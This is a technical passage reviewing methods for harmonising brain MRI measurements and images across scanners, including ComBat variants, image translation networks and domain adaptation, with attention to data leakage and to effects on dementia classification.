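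Other covariates carry the same risk. In Fortin and colleagues' data, where some sites had older volunteers than others, age explained 23% of the variation in average cortical thickness. This rose to only 26% when the team removed site differences without adjusting for age, but to 33% when they used ComBat and adjusted for age.

### Variants for curves, correlations and repeat scans

Standard ComBat assumes that age has a straight-line effect. Suppose one site scans equal numbers of people aged 40, 60 and 80, whose hippocampi average 5.0, 4.8 and 4.0 cubic centimetres. A second site has an identical scanner and scans only 80-year-olds, who also average 4.0. A straight line fitted to the first site's data predicts 4.1 at age 80, so ComBat estimates a scanner effect of −0.1 that does not exist. ComBat-GAM instead fits a smooth curve, using a generalised additive model.

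CovBat also corrects site differences in how measurements vary together. After ComBat, left and right hippocampal volumes may each have the same mean and spread at every site but match closely at one site and loosely at another. A classifier that combines measurements can then use a large difference between left and right as a clue to the site. CovBat first runs ComBat, then summarises the remaining variation in principal components, which are combinations of measurements that vary together. It equalises the mean and spread of the main components across sites and reconstructs the measurements from them.

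Repeat scans need a different model, because standard ComBat treats two scans of one person as scans of two people. Beer and colleagues developed a longitudinal version that adds a term for each person's typical value. They tested it on cortical thickness in 62 regions, using 663 ADNI participants and 126 scanners. Despite ADNI's common protocol, scanners shifted the measured thickness of every region. Standard ComBat left significant scanner effects in all 62 regions, while longitudinal ComBat left none.

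The benefit for detecting disease was smaller. Beer and colleagues found significantly faster thinning in Alzheimer's patients than in cognitively normal people in 30 regions with longitudinal ComBat, 27 with standard ComBat, and 31 with uncorrected data when the regression included the scanner. In simulations, longitudinal ComBat detected a weak effect in 80% of runs, compared with 78% for uncorrected data and 55% for standard ComBat. Longitudinal ComBat's main advantage over uncorrected data was fewer false alarms. Against a target of 5%, its false alarm rate ranged from 1.8% to 8.6% across regions with no real effect, compared with 4.3% to 14.5% for uncorrected data.

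Neural networks can also learn more complicated site differences than a shift and a scale. *DeepComBat* combines ComBat's statistical approach with an autoencoder, a network that compresses the measurements and then reconstructs them. In a comparison with ComBat, CovBat and two other autoencoder methods, it kept the biological information of interest and left minimal site information. The test used the same number of ADNI participants as Beer and colleagues' study but divided them into only two "sites", with 280 people scanned on Siemens machines and 383 on other makes. This is a much coarser division than 126 scanners, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with many small sites.

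Networks that ignore covariates can remove signs of disease when one site has more patients. DeepResBat addresses this by first estimating the covariate effects with decision trees, which can capture nonlinear effects and interactions, and subtracting them. It then uses a network to remove site differences from the remainder and adds the covariate effects back. If diagnosis is one of the covariates, the method still requires a diagnosis for every scan it corrects.

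### Leakage from the test set

A fair test keeps the test data out of every earlier step. Running ComBat on a whole dataset before dividing it breaks this rule, because the estimated shifts then depend on the test scans. Marzi and colleagues measured the size of this data leakage with simulated thickness values. They set half of the data aside, and within the other half they either ran ComBat on everyone before cross-validation or fitted it separately on each training set.

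With three simulated sites of 25 people each, a classifier trained to identify the site was 33.0% accurate on held-out data, which is chance. Its accuracy was 34.0% with ComBat fitted on the training sets alone and 25.3% with ComBat fitted on everyone. The last figure is below chance because ComBat makes each site's overall average equal, so if the people in a site's training set lie slightly above that average, those in its test set must lie below it. The classifier therefore learns differences between sites that are reversed in the test set. As a result, fitting ComBat on everyone makes it appear to remove site differences better than it does.

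Leakage also made age prediction look more accurate. With 36 simulated sites of 25 people each, the average error was 7.27 years with leakage and 8.11 years on held-out data. With 250 people per site, the errors were almost equal (7.08 and 7.12 years). On real scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites, the error was 7.35 years with leakage and 7.55 without. A classifier identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 28% before correction, 6% after leaky correction and 7% after clean correction. Marzi and colleagues repeated the site test for two types of measurement in four age groupings. Clean correction removed all detectable site information in only one of the eight cases, whereas leaky correction appeared to do so in at least four.

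Using diagnosis as a covariate can cause a more serious leak. The correction formula contains *Xβ*, so if *X* includes diagnosis, correcting a new patient's data requires the very diagnosis the classifier is meant to predict. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) tested the consequences with ADNI data in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*. They took 100 patients with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 controls from one site, and 10 patients and 100 controls from another. For comparison, they drew a sample with equal numbers of patients and controls at each site. The table gives the AUC for detecting patients from cortical thickness. The ComBat rows use software that allows for nonlinear covariate effects.

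| Treatment of the data | Diagnosis tied to site | Equal groups at each site |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ComBat without diagnosis | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ComBat with diagnosis, using the test diagnoses | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ComBat with diagnosis, fitted on everyone | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The drop from 0.81 to 0.64 shows the effect from the two-site example in real data. But the uncorrected 0.81 is probably inflated, because the classifier can use the site as a shortcut. Correction did even more damage in age prediction. When Nieto and colleagues gave each of four datasets its own age range and left age out of the covariates, the average error rose from 6.2 to 15.9 years, because the model predicted about the same age for everyone.

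PrettYharmonize is the team's own method for avoiding the leak. It corrects each new scan twice, once as if the person were a patient and once as if the person were healthy. A classifier scores both versions, and a final model combines the scores. On simulated data where the groups differed only by site, it lowered balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, so it removed most of the site shortcut but not always all of it. Its AUC of 0.84 in the table is well above the 0.71 at balanced sites, and some of that difference probably also comes from the shortcut.

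A simpler option is to set *δ* to 1. The terms containing *Xβ* then cancel, and the corrected value is just *y* − *γ*. Researchers could therefore use the training patients' diagnoses to estimate the shifts, then apply them to a new patient without knowing that patient's diagnosis. This would leave differences in scatter uncorrected. Nieto and colleagues did not test this version.

### Scanners without an estimated correction

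ComBat has no *γ* or *δ* for a scanner that was missing from the data it was fitted to, so it cannot correct scans from that scanner. For the same reason, it cannot be used in a test that holds out a whole site unless some of that site's scans are included in the fit.

A few local scans are enough to run the software but not to estimate the shift well. Beer and colleagues needed at least two scans per scanner, so they dropped the 16 of ADNI's 142 scanners that had only one. If hippocampal volumes have a standard deviation of 0.5 cubic centimetres, an average over 25 people has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the scanner shift in the example above. With 100 people, the standard error is 0.05. A scanner software upgrade can change the shift, and the hospital would then need new scans.

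The local patients must also resemble the training group or have known diagnoses. Suppose half of the people in the training data are ill but only 20% of those at a new clinic are, and that ill and healthy people have the same volumes as before. The clinic's average will be 0.3 higher for that reason alone, and ComBat run without diagnoses will treat this as a scanner difference. Travelling-subject data would avoid the error, but collecting them is expensive.

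Garcia-Dias, Scarpazza and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroharmony*, tried to predict ComBat's correction from the scan itself. They ran ComBat on volumes from 15,026 healthy people and 62 scanners, then trained a model to predict the correction for each of 101 regions from 68 measures of image quality, such as noise and contrast, along with age, sex and the original volumes. They tested the model on 454 people from 16 scanners not used in training. After correction, most regions no longer differed from the training data at a significance threshold of 0.001.

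That threshold is lenient, since smaller differences can remain below it. Testing on 16 scanners was also easier than it sounds, because 313 of the 454 people were scanned on one UK Biobank scanner and the training data included another scanner from the same study. The regions that still differed included both lateral ventricles, which widen in Alzheimer's disease.

All the participants were healthy, and Garcia-Dias and colleagues say they do not know whether the method works for patients. It might not, because the model uses the original volumes to predict the correction and could treat a hippocampus shrunken by disease as one that the scanner made look small.

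### Effect on classification

In Nieto and colleagues' balanced experiments, no correction clearly improved on simply pooling the data. AUCs for dementia or mild cognitive impairment were all 0.71, AUCs for sex were between 0.91 and 0.92, and errors in predicting age were between 6.0 and 6.3 years. Fortin and colleagues found that ComBat improved age prediction with linear regression but made little difference with a more flexible model. These tests had scans from every site in both the training and test sets. A classifier can learn to allow for scanner differences that are present in its training data, so the results are weak evidence of how well these corrections would work at a new hospital.

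In *Mitigating MRI Domain Shift in Sex Classification*, Sharifian, Azimi and colleagues (2025) trained a three-dimensional network to tell men from women on IXI, a set of scans of healthy people from three London hospitals. They tested it on OASIS-3, then did the reverse. They applied ComBat to the image itself, treating each of about two million voxels as a measurement. Balanced accuracy rose from 50% to 61% on OASIS-3 and from 58% to 63% on IXI. The gain on IXI is very small, as plain accuracy rose from 54.0% to 58.6%, or about four more correct answers out of some 87 test scans.

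Even these gains may be overstated. Sharifian and colleagues ran ComBat on both collections together, including the test scans, and set it to preserve differences between the sexes. Each corrected voxel where *δ* is not 1 then carries a small trace of the person's recorded sex, equal to *Xβ* × (1 − 1/*δ*), which a network could pick up across millions of voxels. The proportion of men was similar in the two collections, 44% in IXI and 40% in OASIS-3, so the team could have left sex out without much risk of removing real differences.

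Other choices may have weakened the correction. The team treated IXI as one site, whereas Marzi and colleagues counted its three hospitals separately. The team also describes resizing the images and rescaling their brightness, but not aligning the brains. Without alignment, the same voxel can lie in the hippocampus in one person and beside it in another, so a single shift for that voxel has no clear meaning.

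On IXI, the AUC appeared to improve far more than balanced accuracy, rising from 0.583 to 0.855. However, the two AUCs are probably not comparable. Before correction, the AUC equalled the balanced accuracy for all three networks tested, which happens when the AUC is calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of scores. If 0.855 is right, the corrected network ranked people much better than its balanced accuracy of 63% suggests. If scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the best cut-off would give a balanced accuracy of about 77%, so much of the remaining loss may come from a cut-off that no longer suits the new data.

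## Translating images from one scanner's appearance to another's

ComBat was designed for tables of measurements, but many classifiers take the whole scan as input. Image harmonisation changes the scan's voxels. A neural network converts a scan from one machine into an image of the same brain as another machine might have recorded it. Any classifier or segmentation program can then use the result. Similar networks can also make MRI-like images from CT.

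### Rescaling and histogram matching

The simplest methods change only brightness. Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested one of them in *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements*. They scanned 39 healthy adults twice in one session on one Siemens 3T machine, once with a spoiled gradient echo and once with MPRAGE, and rescaled each image so that white matter had a standard brightness. In the 27 people they kept for testing, the volumes measured from the two images still differed by 6.5% in cerebral white matter, 14.3% in the putamen and 3.6% in the hippocampus. Some of this is ordinary variation between repeat scans, but the change of sequence probably explains most of the difference in the putamen.

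Histogram matching can change each brightness level by a different amount, so it can restore contrast between tissues. However, it assumes that both brains contain the same share of each tissue. If fluid fills 20% of the voxels in a healthy reference image and 25% in a patient's, matching gives the darkest 20% of the patient's voxels the brightness of fluid and the next 5% the brightness of grey matter. A fifth of the patient's fluid then looks like tissue. The brightest fluid voxels tend to lie at the edge of the ventricles, where they include some tissue, so the ventricles look smaller and part of the evidence of disease disappears.

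### Learning from people scanned twice

A supervised translator learns from people scanned under both protocols. If *a* is a scan under the first protocol, *b* is the same person's scan under the second and *f* is the network, the simplest loss is the average of |*f*(*a*) − *b*| over all voxels, known as the L1 loss. DeepHarmony, a supervised method from 2019, uses a U-Net for *f*. This type of network compresses an image into a coarse summary and then rebuilds it, with direct connections that carry fine detail past the coarse stage. Lu and colleagues applied DeepHarmony in three steps:

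1. They trained three U-Nets to turn slices from one protocol into slices from the other, one for each direction in which a head can be sliced.
2. At each voxel they took the median of the three results.
3. They trained three more U-Nets to make real scans from the target protocol resemble the translated ones. Every image then passes through a network, so a difference in noise or smoothness cannot reveal which scans were translated.

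Paired training requires scans of the same people on both scanners, but it needs few people. DeepHarmony's developers scanned eight, according to *Deep Learning in Large and Multi-Site Structural Brain MR Imaging Datasets*, and Lu and colleagues trained on 12. Collecting paired scans is impossible if a hospital's archived scans came from a machine that no longer exists.

### Unpaired scans and cycle consistency

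Unpaired methods need only a set of scans from each machine, and the sets can show different people. CycleGAN, a widely used example, is based on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. A translator *f* turns scans from machine A into images that resemble those from machine B. A discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image is a real scan from B, and *f* learns to raise that probability for the images it produces.

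Nothing so far ties the output to the patient, so *f* could return a convincing image of somebody else's brain. CycleGAN therefore trains a second translator, *g*, in the opposite direction, and penalises any difference between the original scan and the version that comes back after both steps. The loss for *f* is

−log *D*(*f*(*a*)) + |*g*(*f*(*a*)) − *a*|.

Cycle consistency doesn't guarantee that the translated image is correct. Zuo, Dewey and colleagues (2021), in *Information-based Disentangled Representation Learning for Unsupervised MR Harmonization*, note that a model can still learn "circle–square–circle", where the first translation, *f*, changes a shape and the second, *g*, changes it back. CycleGAN also handles only two scanners at a time, so covering every pair of the 126 ADNI scanners in Beer and colleagues' study would take 7,875 models.

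### Separating anatomy from scanner style

CALAMITI, the method that Zuo and colleagues propose instead, takes advantage of the fact that hospitals often acquire T1-weighted and T2-weighted images of a patient in one session. The two images show the same anatomy with different contrast. Training has four parts:

1. An anatomy encoder turns each image into a map that assigns every voxel to one of a few categories, which leaves little room for information about brightness. A small loss penalises differences between the T1-weighted and T2-weighted maps.
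2. A contrast encoder receives a different slice from the same scan and summarises it in a short code. The code can describe the scan's contrast but not the anatomy of the slice that the network has to rebuild. A further loss limits how much information the code can hold.
3. A decoder combines one of the two maps, chosen at random, with the code. The main loss compares the result with the real image voxel by voxel.
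4. A discriminator tries to tell from a map whether the scan came from a chosen reference site, and the anatomy encoder learns to make this impossible.

To harmonise a scan, CALAMITI's decoder combines the scan's anatomy map with the target site's contrast code. Adding a new site doesn't require the original training data, because only the last layers of the encoders need retraining, on the new site's images. However, *Superpixel-ComBat modeling* found that CALAMITI tended to over-correct the contrast differences between GE and Philips scans.

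Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *HACA3*, dropped the assumption that two types of MRI show identical anatomy. FLAIR, a T2-weighted type that darkens fluid, shows the white matter lesions of multiple sclerosis more clearly than T1-weighted MRI does, so forcing the two maps to agree discards information. HACA3 uses a contrastive loss on small patches of the maps:

loss = −log [ e^(*q*·*p*) / (e^(*q*·*p*) + average of e^(*q*·*n*)) ]

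Here *q* is a patch from one map, and *p* is the patch at the same place in the map of the same person's other image. The *n* patches come from the original images or from other places in the maps. The product *q*·*p* measures similarity. If *p* and the *n* patches are equally similar to *q*, the loss is 0.69, and if the product for *p* is higher by 2, the loss falls to 0.13. Matching patches only have to be more alike than unrelated ones. HACA3 also estimates how badly artefacts affect each image and gives poor images less weight when it combines the maps.

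Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, retrained HACA3 on 996 people from 132 scanners, after sharpening the thick-slice scans with super-resolution software. They tested the old and new versions on scans of one healthy man from 116 scanners. The coefficient of variation of his measured cerebral white matter volume fell from 6.2% without harmonisation to 1.8% with the old version and 1.5% with the new one. For the ventricles, it fell from 4.1% to 2.9% and 2.6%. The two versions did not differ significantly, although the new one was trained on data from six times as many scanners.

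These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. A translator that returned the same average brain for everyone would reduce the variation to zero, and scans of one man cannot show whether translation preserves differences between people. The team tested HACA3 only on healthy people and people with multiple sclerosis.

In Lu and colleagues' comparison, HACA3 reduced the average difference between the two protocols to below 3% in every region, although neither protocol was in its training data. ComBat hardly changed the 3.6% difference in the hippocampus. The developers of HACA3 and DeepHarmony were among the authors, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

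### Flows and diffusion models

Some newer methods avoid adversarial training or rely on it less. *Harmonizing flows* (2025) uses a normalising flow, a network of reversible steps that can calculate how probable an image is, given the scans it was trained on. The method trains a flow on one site's scans, then adjusts a second network until its versions of another site's scans are also probable under that flow.

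Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. Lan, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion based multi-domain neuroimaging harmonization method with preservation of anatomical details*, use one model for all sites:

1. An extractor network draws a map of the anatomy in each training scan. One loss compares the map with the outlines that an edge-detection program finds, and another rewards the extractor when a separate network cannot identify the site from the map.
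2. Software adds random noise to the scan in up to 100 steps. The main network receives the noisy scan, the map and a code for the site, and learns to estimate both the noise and the clean scan. Its loss is the sum of the absolute errors in the two estimates.
3. To harmonise a scan, the network starts from pure noise, the patient's map and the target site's code, and predicts a clean image in one jump. Software then adds back 20 steps' worth of noise, and the network removes it step by step to fill in finer detail.

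The image starts from noise, so all patient-specific information has to come through the map. Lan and colleagues judged the results by image quality and by how consistent brain volumes and counts of small fluid spaces around blood vessels became. *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025), another diffusion method, tested age prediction on an unseen scanner. Neither evaluation included diagnosis.

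### Removing contrast agent from Paris hospital scans

Scans taken before and after an injection of contrast agent form pairs without patients having to travel between scanners. *Contrast-enhanced to non-contrast-enhanced image translation to exploit a clinical data warehouse* used such pairs from the Greater Paris archive to train networks that remove the agent's effects. After excluding 52 pairs with extremely large lesions, the team selected 307 pairs in which the scan without the agent was of good or medium quality. They trained on 230 pairs and tested on 77. The contrast-enhanced scan was also of good or medium quality in 26 of the test pairs and poor in the other 51.

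The study compared three kinds of U-Net, each trained first with the L1 loss alone and then with a discriminator as well. Adding the discriminator did not significantly change image similarity. The table gives results for the network with the lowest error, which was trained with a discriminator. The values in it come from comparing each image with the patient's real scan without contrast agent. The volumes are average absolute differences in cubic centimetres.

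| Measure | Real scan with agent (26 better pairs) | Translated scan (26 better pairs) | Real scan with agent (51 poor pairs) | Translated scan (51 poor pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error in brightness | 4.14% | 2.69% | 3.71% | 2.86% |
| Structural similarity (1 is identical) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Grey matter volume | 26.7 | 9.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 |
| White matter volume | 10.8 | 6.4 | 25.4 | 14.5 |
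| Fluid volume | 61.6 | 18.3 | 69.6 | 17.1 |

The contrast agent changed measured grey matter volume by about as much as the 30 cubic centimetre difference between the GE and Philips scanners in Brussels. Software overestimated grey matter and underestimated fluid on the contrast-enhanced scans, and translating the images removed most of this bias.

Translation improved the tissues' total volumes more than their locations. The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In the better pairs, translation raised the score from 0.63 to 0.80 for fluid, but the score fell from 0.88 to 0.87 for grey matter and from 0.93 to 0.91 for white matter. A total volume can be nearly right because errors in different places cancel out, so an accurate total is little help to a classifier that depends on the shape of the hippocampus. The study did not measure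 the hippocampus separately.

Translation could also replace one shortcut with another. To save memory, the team reduced each scan to 128 voxels along every side, which tripled the volume each voxel covered. They enlarged the results afterwards, so translated scans are probably smoother than real ones. If most translated scans come from people without dementia, a classifier could use smoothness as a shortcut instead of the contrast agent. To avoid this, the team suggests also passing the scans without contrast agent through the network. They did not test a disease classifier on the translated images.

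### How a translator can add or erase disease

A translator that learns to match a target collection of images can also match how common the disease is there. Suppose 60% of a hospital's scans show a shrunken hippocampus, but only 20% of scans in the target research cohort do. If the translated scans match the cohort exactly, the translator must have erased the shrinkage in at least two-thirds of the hospital's affected patients. In the opposite direction, it would have to add shrinkage to half of the unaffected people. ComBat has a similar problem when researchers leave the diagnosis out of its model, but a translated scan can also mislead a doctor because it looks genuine.

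Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, demonstrated the effect with simulated brain tumour scans. They trained 33 networks to turn FLAIR images into T1-weighted ones, one for each combination of three types of loss and 11 proportions of tumour images in the target set, from 0% to 100%. They then translated the same 300 test images with each network and used a classifier to look for tumours in the translated images.

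When CycleGAN's target set contained more tumours, the classifier found tumours more often in the translated images, including those of healthy brains. A GAN trained on paired scans gave more stable results, although its voxel errors still changed with the share of tumours. A network trained on paired scans with an L1 loss showed the least bias, but it failed on tumours when its training set contained none.

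That last result matters for translators that learn only from healthy volunteers, like the 12 people in Lu and colleagues' training set. Training on healthy volunteers avoids an imbalance in disease, but it gives the network no examples of a badly shrunken brain. CALAMITI and the method of Lan and colleagues have a different weakness because they train the anatomy maps to hide the site. If one site has more patients, the maps could lose some signs of disease along with the scanner differences. The losses that compare rebuilt images with real ones discourage this.

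Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to interpret translated images directly, but don't object to using them to train other models. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021) suggests an extra loss that checks the translation within marked areas, such as a tumour. For dementia, this could be the hippocampus. Where the diagnoses are known, choosing training sets with the same mix of diagnoses and ages at both sites would address the cause more directly.

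### Why similarity scores miss the problem

Most studies of translation report the mean absolute error, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (which is based on the squared error) or structural similarity, which compares average brightness, contrast and pattern. All three are averages over many voxels, so errors in a structure as small as the hippocampus can barely change them. For example, a translator could hide a 20% loss of volume in two hippocampi of 5 cubic centimetres each by filling 2 cubic centimetres of fluid with false tissue. If fluid and tissue differ by 40% of the brightness range and the brain measures 1,200 cubic centimetres, this would raise the mean absolute error by only 0.07 percentage points. By comparison, the mean absolute error in the Paris study averaged 2.69%, with a standard deviation of 1.68 points between patients.

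Without paired scans, researchers often compare the translated image with the original, but a program that changes nothing gets a perfect score. Some, including Lan and colleagues, also use the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of the translated images with those of real images from the target site. Erasing disease that is rare at the target site could improve this score. Testing whether a classifier can still identify the scanner has the same weakness if the scanners served different patients.

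Lu and colleagues simulated shrinkage of the hippocampus and checked whether each method preserved it. Images with and without shrinkage could not be distinguished after applying ComBat fitted to the test scans, but they could be when ComBat had been fitted beforehand to scans of other people. HACA3 gave the most consistent volumes in most of the regions that the simulation left unchanged.

Doctors can also grade scans before and after translation. *A three-dimensional deep learning model for inter-site harmonization of structural MR images* found excellent agreement between the two sets of grades for shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe and good agreement for shrinkage of the whole cortex. *Development of head-to-head and longitudinal CycleGAN algorithm for MRI harmonization* found that translating follow-up scans of people with brain metastases did not significantly affect how often readers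 reported a change in the disease. Coarse grades can still miss small alterations that affect a classifier.

### Effect on Alzheimer's classification

*Enhancing magnetic resonance imaging-driven Alzheimer's disease classification performance using generative adversarial learning* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes a generative adversarial network that makes 1.5T scans resemble 3T scans. The data came from 151 ADNI participants who had both types of scan at the same visit, 60% of whom were used for training. The generator calculates a correction for each voxel and adds it to the 1.5T scan. It is trained with three losses: the error against the real 3T scan, how well a discriminator can tell the generated scan from a real one, and the error of an Alzheimer's classifier trained at the same time. The table compares this classifier with one trained on the original 1.5T scans.

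| Test data | AUC, original 1.5T | AUC, translated | Accuracy, original 1.5T | Accuracy, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI (held-out people) | 0.907 | 0.932 | 84.0% | 82.1% |
| AIBL | 0.934 | 0.940 | 88.7% | 92.9% |
| NACC | 0.870 | 0.907 | 81.6% | 84.3% |

NACC is the most informative test, because its 565 scans come from many US centres that did not share a single protocol. The AIBL sample included only 14 patients with Alzheimer's, so one more correct diagnosis raises the measured sensitivity by 7 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues' confidence intervals come from repeating the training 25 times, so they leave out the uncertainty due to the choice of patients.

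The classifier's loss also rewards the translator for exaggerating differences between patients and controls, which may help classification but makes the images less suitable for doctors. The translated scans had a better signal-to-noise ratio than real 3T scans, but the team calculated this ratio as average brightness divided by the spread of brightness in one slice, so reducing the contrast between tissues would also improve it.

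In *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement*, Caldera, Cavinato and Ieva (2026) trained a translator on 655 scans of healthy people, then trained separate Alzheimer's classifiers on original and translated ADNI scans. Translation raised the AUC from 0.857 to 0.899 and balanced accuracy from 78.3% to 83.2%. IGUANe, an earlier method that translates all sites to one reference site, left the AUC at 0.857 and lowered balanced accuracy to 76.7%, even though its images scored an almost perfect 0.998 against the originals on the pattern component of structural similarity. That score is high partly because removing the skull leaves more uniform background.

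Caldera and colleagues used cross-validation on 353 ADNI participants and kept each person's scans in the same fold, but not each site's, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work at a new hospital. Translation also left much of the scanner information in place. A network identified which of seven combinations of scanner and site a scan came from, with a balanced accuracy of 92% before translation and 61% afterwards, where chance is 14%.

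Of these studies, only Zhou's and Caldera's tested a dementia classifier, and neither used routine hospital scans. The AUC gains of 0.01 to 0.04 therefore apply to research cohorts. These results don't show whether translation would recover the accuracy that classifiers lose in a hospital, where some patients have diseases missing from the translator's training data.

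## Adapting the network to a new hospital

Image translation changes each scan to suit the classifier, whereas the methods in this section change the classifier itself. Domain adaptation uses some scans from the new hospital, with or without diagnoses. Domain generalisation aims for a network that works at hospitals that contributed no scans to its training.

### Matching features with unlabelled scans

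The middle layers of a network turn each scan into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layers calculate the diagnosis from them. If a new scanner alters the features, the last layers receive values unlike those they were trained on. Measuring this change doesn't require diagnoses. Developers can run research scans and hospital scans through the same network and train it with the loss

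task loss on research scans + *λ* × distance between the two sets of features.

The task loss penalises wrong diagnoses, and *λ* sets the weight of the distance between the two sets of features. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of the two sets, usually after a transformation that makes differences in spread and shape count too. Correlation alignment compares how the features vary together. Both are fairly stable to train, but Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021) argue in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* that scanner differences in MRI are too complicated for such a simple condition to remove completely.

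Adversarial training replaces the distance with a second small network, the site predictor, which tries to name the site of a scan from its features. The layers that produce the features are trained to minimise

task loss − *λ* × site loss,

where the site loss is −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the site predictor gives to the correct site. The minus sign rewards features that make the site hard to name. Meanwhile, the site predictor is learning to make its own loss as small as possible. A gradient reversal layer between the features and the site predictor lets one round of training serve both aims:

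1. On the way forward, the layer passes the features to the site predictor unchanged.
2. The software then works backwards from the site loss and calculates the gradient, which shows how each weight affects the loss. The site predictor's weights change so as to reduce it.
3. The reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −*λ* before passing it on, so the layers that produce the features change in the direction that increases the site loss.

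The task loss sends its own gradient to the same layers without any reversal.

Features can still contain site information when the site loss is high. When Dinsdale and colleagues trained a network this way on two datasets, its site predictor was right only 7.2% of the time. Swapping its two answers would have made it right about 93% of the time, so the features still strongly indicated the site.

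They therefore used a different method, site unlearning, with three steps for every batch of scans. The first improves the main task, and the second trains the site predictor while the features stay fixed. The third fixes the site predictor and changes the features to reduce a confusion loss:

confusion loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where *N* is the number of scanners and each *p* is the probability given to one of them. The loss is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. With two scanners it is 0.69 for a 50:50 prediction and 1.20 for a 90:10 prediction, whichever scanner is the right one. A predictor that is confidently wrong is therefore penalised as much as one that is confidently right.

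Dinsdale and colleagues tested the method on predicting healthy people's ages from T1-weighted scans. The data came from UK Biobank, OASIS and Whitehall II, which each used a different Siemens scanner. After ordinary training on all three, a new site predictor could identify the scanner from the features with 96% accuracy. Unlearning reduced this to 34%, close to the 33% expected by chance.

The table shows the average error in years on a dataset left out of training altogether. The middle column gives the results for a simpler remedy, which calculates the task loss separately for each scanner so that the largest dataset doesn't dominate.

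| Dataset left out | Ordinary training | Separate loss per scanner | Separate loss plus unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |
| OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Whitehall II | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |

Unlearning clearly beat the simpler remedy in one of three cases. That result is surprisingly good, since the error of 3.38 years equals that reported for a network whose training set included 5,508 UK Biobank scans. In a separate test on 16 scanners from the autism collection ABIDE, some with only 27 training scans, unlearning cut the accuracy of scanner identification from 55.9% to 6.4%, again about chance. It also improved age prediction at every site but one. Dinsdale and colleagues did not test the method on diagnosing disease.

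### Why removing site information can cost accuracy

Suppose a research cohort and a hospital each scan 1,000 people. In the cohort 500 are ill, and in the hospital 100 are. If the features carry no site information, their distribution is the same in both places, so any classifier using only these features must flag the same share of people in both.

If the research cohort and the hospital sample each have 1,000 people, with 500 ill in the cohort and 100 at the hospital, a classifier that is perfect on the cohort flags 500 people there. If adaptation makes it flag the same number at the hospital, at least 400 healthy people there get a wrong result. Its specificity at the hospital can't exceed 56%, even if it finds every ill person. A classifier that flags 100 people in each group could be perfect at the hospital but would miss at least 400 patients in the cohort. In general, the error rates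 in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their disease rates, 40 percentage points here. Because only the research scans have diagnoses, training reduces errors on the cohort and leaves them at the hospital.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related bound that also covers partial alignment:

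error in cohort + error in hospital ≥ ½ × (*d*(labels) − *d*(features))².

*d* is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two places, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. In the example, *d*(labels) is 0.38, so with perfectly aligned features the bound is only 7 percentage points, much weaker than the direct count. The bound is useful because it shows that the minimum error rises as the features become more alike.

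Matching the features can also fail when both sites have the same disease rate. In a second example from Zhao and colleagues, the inputs at one site lie between −1 and 0, and the upper half are positive. At the other site they lie between 1 and 2, and the lower half are positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies everyone correctly. If a network shifts both groups onto the range from 0 to 1, the features match, but a high value means positive at one site and negative at the other. For any classifier that uses these features, the error rates at the two sites add up to 100%.

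Zhao and colleagues also trained networks with gradient reversal to recognise handwritten digits across three collections in which the digits occur at different rates. Accuracy on the new collection rose for fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the original collection kept improving. A hospital without diagnoses for its scans would have no direct way of knowing when to stop training.

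One remedy is to match the features within each diagnosis instead of overall, which is the aim of *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020). In the example above, the developers could give each ill person in the cohort a weight of 0.2 and each healthy person a weight of 1.8, to match the hospital's disease rate of 10%. They would need a good estimate of that rate.

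Another remedy is to have the network unlearn site differences using only comparable people. Dinsdale and colleagues selected participants from UK Biobank and OASIS so that the two groups' ages overlapped by only ten years. After ordinary training, the errors in predicted age were 9.7 years on UK Biobank and 13.6 on OASIS. Unlearning on everybody reduced them to 4.2 and 4.3 years, and unlearning only on people in the shared age range reduced them slightly further, to 3.9 and 4.0. For disease classifiers, the team suggests unlearning on healthy controls alone. The hospital would then have to identify some healthy people, and the scanner would have to affect diseased and healthy brains in the same way.

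Unlabelled scans can also serve as extra training data. In pseudo-labelling, the network diagnoses the hospital's scans, and developers retrain it on its high-confidence predictions. Confident mistakes then become training labels, which is a real danger for dementia classifiers. On OASIS-3, all four methods whose probabilities *AdaptAD* compares overestimated the risk of impairment across the whole range, so pseudo-labels there would probably have marked too many people as impaired.

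### Training without any hospital scans

If a hospital can provide no scans in advance, developers can still vary the training data or change the network's design. Augmentation randomly alters properties of the training scans, such as brightness, noise or sharpness, but keeps the diagnosis the same. Multi-site training uses real variation between scans from different sites, though Mårtensson and colleagues found that it helped at only one of two unseen clinics. Design changes, such as the instance normalisation in Song and colleagues' Samsung classifier, can also help.

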